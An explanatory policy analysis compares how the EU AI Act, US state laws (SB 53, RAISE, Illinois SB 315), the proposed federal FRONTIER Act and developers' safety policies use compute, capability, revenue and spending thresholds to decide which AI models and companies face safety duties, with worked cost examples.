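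The Commission's reading of high-impact capabilities helps the provider, because the required level rises with the most advanced models while the compute line stays fixed. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the compute set by the EU line and still scored well below GPT-4o on the proposed benchmark basket. A provider that finished a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B in late 2026 would have a strong argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because the best models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o.

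However, most providers would have to argue from capability forecasts, which Heim and Koessler consider highly unreliable. Providers can also easily understate a forecast when a low one would exempt them. A finished model gives better evidence, but its provider will usually have had to notify long before. The guidelines don't describe a later point at which a provider that gave notice before training can show that its model turned out mediocre.

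They also leave open how many models count as the most advanced, or how close a model has to come. Read literally, "match or exceed" could exempt every model slightly behind the leaders. Erben and colleagues suggested using compute to pick out the top 10 to 20, but the Commission has not adopted this outside advice as its position. If the Commission drew the line at 20 models and the forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 proved right, about 145 of them would have at least an arguable case for exemption.

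A provider may instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out the most obvious argument, that safeguards make the model safe. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the provider has to keep assessing and reducing that risk. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would work. Having very few users may not be enough, because the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm that doesn't depend on reach.

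The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so a provider could ask the Court to apply a lower standard than "manifestly".

### How the presumption moves the cost

Without the presumption, the Commission would have to test every model that might match the leaders. At the earlier figures of 37 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP and $500,000 a review, that would cost $18.5 million a year. With the presumption, the Commission has to assess only the models whose providers object. If ten providers objected each year, and each case took two officials four weeks at $5,000 a week each, the assessments would cost $400,000 a year.

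Some of the difference is a real saving, because a provider already has most of the evidence. It knows the design and the data, and it runs benchmarks for its own purposes. The rest comes from providers of harmless models that never object and instead bear the cost of complying with duties their models didn't warrant.

The presumption also places the burden of delay on the provider. Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the duties, and the guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal test. If it accepts them, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision.

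A successful objection therefore saves a provider only the cost of the duties that remain after the Commission's decision. Suppose the duties cost $3 million in total, spread evenly over 18 months, and the Commission takes six months to decide. Success would save $2 million, so a rebuttal costing $200,000 is worth trying if it has more than a 10% chance. If two-thirds of the spending falls in the first six months, as it may when the main evaluations come before release, success would save only $1 million and the chance would have to be more than 20%.

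Developers of open models have more to gain from objecting to a systemic-risk classification, because it would remove two exemptions. The Act otherwise exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, and exempts their providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there.

The Commission must still give reasons for accepting or rejecting each rebuttal. Before rejecting one, it must also send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves to have been misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. This gives some protection against a provider that deliberately understated its model's capabilities, provided someone finds out.

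### Below the line

The presumption doesn't help the Commission with a model that used little compute. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-R1, to train a model that matches the best available. Article 51 classifies it as a model with systemic risk from that moment, and its provider must comply with the extra duties. But under the guidelines the provider doesn't have to notify anyone, because notice is currently required only for passing the compute line or making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

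The one-third rule for companies that modify somebody else's model can cover developers that used far less than 10^25 FLOP. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one has high-impact capabilities too. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, its limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The original model in the worked example used 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that knows this has a limit of 9 × 10^24 and could modify the model with 5 × 10^24 without being covered. The same modification would be covered if the company couldn't find out or estimate the original figure.

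For any other capable model below the line, the Commission has to act. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. It then has to consider the seven criteria in *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute, or its estimated cost, duration or energy use
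- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its impact on the EU market through its reach
- the number of registered end users

Three of the seven criteria measure what went into training, and only the fifth directly covers test results. A capable model that used little compute will probably look unremarkable on the first three, so the Commission would need to rely heavily on the fifth. The sixth is easier to apply because the Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. But an ordinary customer-service model could reach that number, since it measures popularity rather than danger. In 2025 the Commission's science service published six outside studies, including one on reach and one on the benchmark basket.

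If the Commission designates a model, the provider's duties normally start when it learns of the decision, which avoids the retroactive risk of a failed rebuttal. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and it can ask again every six months after that. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can still designate its model, but the duties then run from the moment the model met the test, and the Commission can fine the provider.

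| Step | What the provider pays for | What the Commission pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating compute | Paperwork, about $20,000 in the worked example | Nothing |
| Notification | A short notice within two weeks | Reading it |
| Rebuttal | Benchmarks or forecasts, and the duties in the meantime | Assessment, hearing and a reasoned decision |
| Designation below the line | Supplying information if the Commission asks | Finding the model and proving the case |
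| Reassessment after six months | New evidence | A fresh decision |

The EU's scheme is weakest in the case shown in the fourth row, where the Commission bears nearly the whole cost of finding a missed model and the provider has no duty to tell the Commission about it. The lower, notice-only line modelled on merger control would give the Commission a set of models to check.

### Evaluations of models already covered

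Most of the capability testing happens after a model is covered. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific measures providers can take to meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the Commission has confirmed that following it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

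*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to evaluate any covered model, but must show in some other way that its methods are good enough.

The Commission expects providers to keep assessing risk throughout a model's life, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Providers' measures must be proportionate to the risk, so an evaluation that finds a dangerous ability changes what the provider has to do about the model. Mondaq gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company restricted to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq considers this the kind of staged access that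 the EU guidance suggests.

A reassuring evaluation doesn't remove a model from the covered class, because the guidelines provide no procedure for that. In the invented example of 200 models, a capability review removed about 30 of the 32 harmless models above the compute line from coverage. In the EU, those models would stay covered unless their providers had won a rebuttal. If duties cost $3 million per model, covering all 32 would cost $96 million. Proportionality can reduce that bill, since a provider whose evaluations find little danger should need fewer safeguards, but the provider still has to do the evaluations. The EU's two stages therefore mainly determine safeguards, while coverage stays close to a plain compute trigger with an appeal.

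The provider also pays for the people who run the second stage. Commitment 8 of the Code requires it to decide who owns, oversees, monitors and independently checks systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company training its first model above the line would have to build much of this from scratch, so the duty is a greater burden for it than for a leading developer that already has these people and resources.

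### Practice up to December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The Commission used its powers within weeks by sending requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported the news that same week, citing the responsible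 commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. One set of requests covered safety and security, including independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

These requests come before any formal investigation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model, at which point the EU would start paying for capability reviews itself. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have a working, though not necessarily complete, list of these providers.

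That list is not public. The Commission doesn't seem to have published how many notifications it has received, how many providers have contested classification or what it decided. Nor does it seem to have published a list of models designated under Annex XIII. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the presumption catches many mediocre models, or whether "manifestly" is as strict as it sounds. (The Commission did designate ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, but National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* explains that this was under a different law, because ChatGPT had passed 45 million monthly users.)

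The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for models they placed on the market before August 2025. This probably covers most of the roughly 30 models that had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does not seem to have published such an act by December 2026, so the compute line appears unchanged. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the line within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the Act in July, but National Law Review's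 *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the changes mainly as later deadlines for high-risk systems and simpler procedures.

Raising the line would reduce the number of notices and shift the burden of proof from providers to the Commission. The 2028 forecast implies that 84 models would lose the presumption if the line rose to 10^26. Any of them that matched the most advanced models would still meet the legal test, but the Commission would have to prove it. The low line leaves the burden with providers, including those whose models are no longer close to the frontier. It makes little work for the Commission as long as few providers object, which may be one reason the Commission has not hurried to raise it.

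Critics worry more about whether the AI Office has enough people. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations has 36 people. With about 37 new models a year above the compute line, each employee would have roughly one new model, in addition to older models, rebuttals from providers and searches for models below the line. The unit can cope only if providers do the evaluations and it checks a few of them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A Commission official told Soares that the office planned to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

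The summer's security incidents made it harder to defend relying on providers' own accounts. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could produce tips about models below the compute line. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. It has not said when they will be ready or which models it will test first.

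## Company size and compute multiples as other first filters

The EU uses compute to decide who has to prove what a model can do. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois use training compute rather than capability to decide which models a law covers, and company revenue to decide which developers carry the heavier duties. The leading developers have used another simple filter in their own safety policies, running a full evaluation once a model's effective compute has grown by a set factor since the last one.

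### Three state laws with the same two lines

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027. The three texts share almost the same definitions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

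A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. (CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the laws as aimed at models that generate more than $500 million a year, but the line applies to the whole company's revenue from any source.)

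| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the safety framework and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
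| Large developers file a disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Large developers hire an outside auditor | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and, when it releases a frontier model, publish a short transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

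A smaller frontier developer risks little by ignoring its duties, because all three laws reserve their civil penalties for large developers. It also doesn't have to file a disclosure statement, so its transparency report may be the state's only way of learning that it exists. Large developers will be easier to track from 2027, when New York and Illinois start publishing lists of those that have filed. The fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which a company must file.

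New York took longer to adopt these thresholds. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the original act applied to models that passed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue threshold.

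As chips got cheaper, the original act's cost threshold would have exempted a growing range of models above 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every 2.1 years, the same sum would pay for about 2.8 × 10^26 in 2026.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that US states still disagree on key definitions and scope, but the three enacted laws agree on whom they cover. A Utah bill used the same two figures. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

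### Why coverage doesn't depend on a capability test

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. A capability trigger does badly on all three because a review needs a finished model, takes weeks or months, and depends on the developer's cooperation.

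Once a company is covered as a large frontier developer, all three laws require it to describe in its framework how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Capability testing is therefore a compliance cost for a few rich companies, and the state doesn't have to test any models to apply the law.

The criteria resemble those in the California expert report, which came out in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues divide possible thresholds into four families, based on the developer, the cost of making the model, the model itself or its impact. They compare the families by how early the answer is available, how easily someone can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. The evidence on compute, benchmarks and reviews in earlier sections suggests roughly these results:

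| Family | Examples | When the answer is known | Ease of measuring | Checking by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue, number of staff | Before training | Easy | Possible from audited accounts |
| Cost | Training compute, money spent on chips | Shortly before training | Easy, apart from disputes over what to count | Partly possible from cloud bills |
| Model | Benchmark scores, capability reviews | After training | Moderate for benchmarks, hard for reviews | Needs access to the model |
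| Impact | Number of users | After release | Easy once the law defines a user | Depends on the company's records |

Bommasani and colleagues were wary of general measures of a developer's size, because a company with few staff can train a leading model. Among the cost measures, they preferred compute, ideally combined with something else. California's legislature did combine compute with another measure, but it chose company size.

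SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is a poor match for what the California report describes as the frontier. The report's examples of frontier models in March 2025 include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. By the estimates in the earlier seven-model comparison, all three used less compute than the threshold, and R1 used about a twenty-fifth of it, so SB 53 would not have covered any of them.

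### What the revenue line fixes and misses

Revenue is easier to check than compute. A company's accountants know it before training starts, and one figure applies to all its models for a year. It is also hard to game, since few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. The rule on affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the obligations by training a model through a small subsidiary.

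The revenue threshold also protects small developers as training gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations eventually cost a few million dollars, a university spin-off could cross the compute threshold, but it would owe only a transparency report and incident reports. A university itself might owe more, because a large one can take in over $500 million a year from tuition and hospitals. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research.

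This protection also means that the heavier duties don't reach a small firm with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require another law.

In the earlier invented example, 50 models were above the compute line, and 18 of them were dangerous. Suppose small companies made ten of the 50, including three of the dangerous ones, and the heavier duties cost $3 million per model. Exempting small companies saves $21 million on seven harmless models but misses three dangerous ones, so it lowers total cost only if each missed model does less than $7 million of harm. If only one of the ten is dangerous, that threshold rises to $27 million. The case for the exemption is stronger if the duties would drive a small company out of business, since that burden is much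 larger than $3 million.

Revenue also lags behind what a company can do. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and earns $1 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Another might raise billions from investors and train a model using far more than 10^26 operations before it has anything to sell, and it would stay in the lighter tier.

High revenue alone doesn't subject an efficient model to most duties. A company has to meet both the revenue and compute tests, and even then most duties apply only to its frontier models. Suppose a company has released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its next model is better but needed only 5 × 10^25. The company is still a large frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the stronger model or include it in its framework. The exception is California's whistleblower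 protection, which covers risks from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, so it would protect an employee worried about the efficient model.

### Covering the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball, who had argued that compute thresholds push developers to economise on compute, later co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. A company's spending on AI research and development could serve as the trigger instead of compute.

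A company-size trigger would cover even a developer that finds a cheaper way to train, because that developer still spends heavily on research. It also suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting model weights from theft, handling incidents and supervising internal use of unreleased models. These duties depend on the developer's staff and procedures, so it makes little sense to apply them to one model and not the next. A regulator would screen perhaps a dozen companies a year instead of dozens of models.

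Caputo (2025) sets out an older argument for concentrating on large companies. Large-scale pre-training needs resources that regulators can track, and scaling laws roughly predict what each run will produce, so governments can aim their rules and evaluations at the companies best able to bear the burden. Caputo then warns that progress through ever larger pre-training runs may be ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue. The warning applies to company size as well as compute, because if a small team can use reinforcement learning to add a dangerous ability to an open model, a trigger based on the developer's budget will also miss the resulting model.

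Spending is also harder to define than revenue. The companies and the regulator would have to agree on which salaries, chips and failed projects count as AI development. A car maker may spend $1 billion on driver-assistance software without training a general-purpose model, so a law needs another test to exclude it. The law also has to say whether a covered company's duties extend to products such as a translation tool. Proportionate duties can deal with some of this, but deciding what is proportionate for each product again requires a judgement about the model.

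The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, combines a compute threshold with company revenue and spending. It would cover models above 10^26 operations and set two higher tiers for developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A large developer would have gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. A very large developer would have gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, and would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously.

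The following invented companies have all trained a model above the compute line:

| Company | Revenue last year | AI spending over three years | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI developer | $8 billion | $15 billion | Large | Very large |
| Well-funded startup | $60 million | $1.2 billion | Not large | Large |
| Startup with nothing to sell | None | $2 billion | Not large | Not large |
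| Manufacturer with an AI project | $20 billion | $300 million | Large | Not large |

The federal test covers the well-funded startup and excludes the manufacturer, which makes it the better measure of serious AI development. It still exempts the startup with nothing to sell, because a company must also meet the revenue threshold. The bill would partly make up for this by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, whatever the developer's size, after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A small developer could therefore go straight from the lightest duties to an emergency order.

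The bill would let a new official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Better algorithms will keep making dangerous capabilities achievable below the 10^26 compute threshold, and under this design only Congress could lower it in response.

As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas that the three state laws cover. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a revised summary of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. The choice of trigger would then matter in practice, because someone would have to decide whether a $500 million revenue threshold protects the public more than a $1 billion spending threshold. The federal law would be stricter than the state law for the well-funded startup but less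 strict for the manufacturer.

### Compute multiples in company safety policies

A developer also needs a way to decide which of its own models to review in full, since it trains many versions and most differ little from the one before. Between 2023 and 2024, three leading companies each decided to repeat their evaluations whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached a dangerous level, and aimed for a sixfold increase in effective compute between the two points. If a model just avoids the warning and its effective compute then grows fourfold before the next evaluation, it would still take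 another 1.5-fold increase to reach the dangerous level. That margin allows training to continue while the testers work.

In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI said it would run evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

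The frequency of reviews under these rules depends on the pace of progress. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. It then doubles in about 3.3 months, quadruples in 6.7 and grows sixfold in 8.7. If a company has one line of models and each review costs $500,000, a doubling rule costs about $1.8 million a year, a fourfold rule $0.9 million, a sixfold rule $0.7 million and a three-month rule $2 million. Time-based rules would therefore have triggered most of the reviews under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies.

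When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it extended the interval for fine-tuning gains from three months to six, saying that the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. It kept the factor of four but measured it differently. A model now needed a comprehensive assessment if automated tests in risk-relevant areas showed a gain equivalent to four times the effective compute. By then the company was screening in two stages, with cheap tests on each new model and a full review for those that had improved enough.

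| Company | First rule | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times the effective compute, or three months (2023) | 4 times as measured by automated tests, or six months of fine-tuning gains (October 2024); regular Risk Reports (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | More than 2 times, or a major breakthrough (2023) | Every frontier model before outside release, and other systems or updates with a significant gain in capability (April 2025) |
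| Google DeepMind | 6 times, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular evaluation of its strongest models, and of any that might show an exceptional gain (February 2025) |

The replacements rely more on product releases, the calendar and the company's judgement. Reasoning models probably hastened the change, because a rule that measured effective compute by pre-training loss would have missed most of the improvement in a model such as OpenAI's o1. Developers were also releasing improved versions of the same model more often, so each release was a natural time to test.

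The newer rules are simpler but give developers more discretion. "Regular" can mean every month or every year, and a developer decides what counts as an exceptional gain. A release-based rule can also miss a strong model that the company uses only internally, although OpenAI's 2025 version included some internal agents. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. Dropping a compute multiple isn't necessarily a retreat, since the old measure had stopped working well, but nobody outside the companies could have prevented the change.

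### Why a regulator can't easily borrow the multiple

AI developers routinely measure effective compute as part of their research. To test a new training method, a developer trains one model with it and others with the old method, then finds how much compute the old method needs to reach the same loss. If the new method takes 10^24 FLOP and the old one 2.2 × 10^24, the gain is a factor of 2.2. If the developer's next model uses the new method and twice the raw compute of the last, its effective compute is 4.4 times higher, and a rule that requires a review at a fourfold increase would apply.

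The developer has both methods, the data and the chips, and it wants accurate measurements because it plans its spending around them. A regulator would have to obtain some of the company's most valuable secrets to repeat the work. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, rerunning this one comparison would cost about $2.2 million, compared with $20,000 to document a whole training run. Smaller experiments would be cheaper, but a method that helps a small model may help a large one less.

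A modest disagreement about the gain would also determine whether a review is due. If the company's lawyers argued for 1.8 instead of 2.2, effective compute would, by their figure, have grown 3.6 times and no review would be required.

Even a multiple based on raw compute is imprecise, because the European Commission's 30% margin would apply to both totals it compares. If one total is 30% too high and the other 30% too low, a reported fourfold increase could really be anywhere from 2.2-fold to 7.4-fold. Casper and colleagues worry about developers gaming a single count. A multiple depends on two counts, so a company could also greatly raise or lower it by changing what it includes between models.

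The effect of post-training on a model's effective compute depends on the test used to measure it. A reasoning model's effective compute might change little when measured by loss but be many times higher when measured by mathematics scores. A regulator could use a set of benchmarks to avoid relying on the company's records, but that would be a benchmark trigger and would need the same upkeep.

Finally, a multiple can't apply to a developer's first model, which has no earlier model to be four times larger than, so a law would still need a fixed threshold for it. Two companies with equally capable models could also owe reviews at different times, depending on when each last tested. That is sensible when a company is planning its own tests but awkward for a legal duty, which should treat the two companies alike.

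A date is much easier to check because nobody has to estimate an algorithm's efficiency. At 12-fold yearly growth, effective compute increases about 3.5-fold in six months, so a law requiring a review every six months would test a fast-moving developer about as often as Anthropic's fourfold rule. But it would waste reviews on a company whose models had stopped improving, and its reviews would come late after a sudden breakthrough.

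The state laws offer a way to use a company's own compute multiple without measuring it independently. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it assesses capability thresholds and when it has modified a model enough to owe a new transparency report. It could include a compute multiple in either explanation. Failing to follow its own framework would then be a violation, and from 2028 the auditor that Illinois requires could inspect the calculation and check whether the review took place. The developer could still change the rule without anyone's approval, but it would have to publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.
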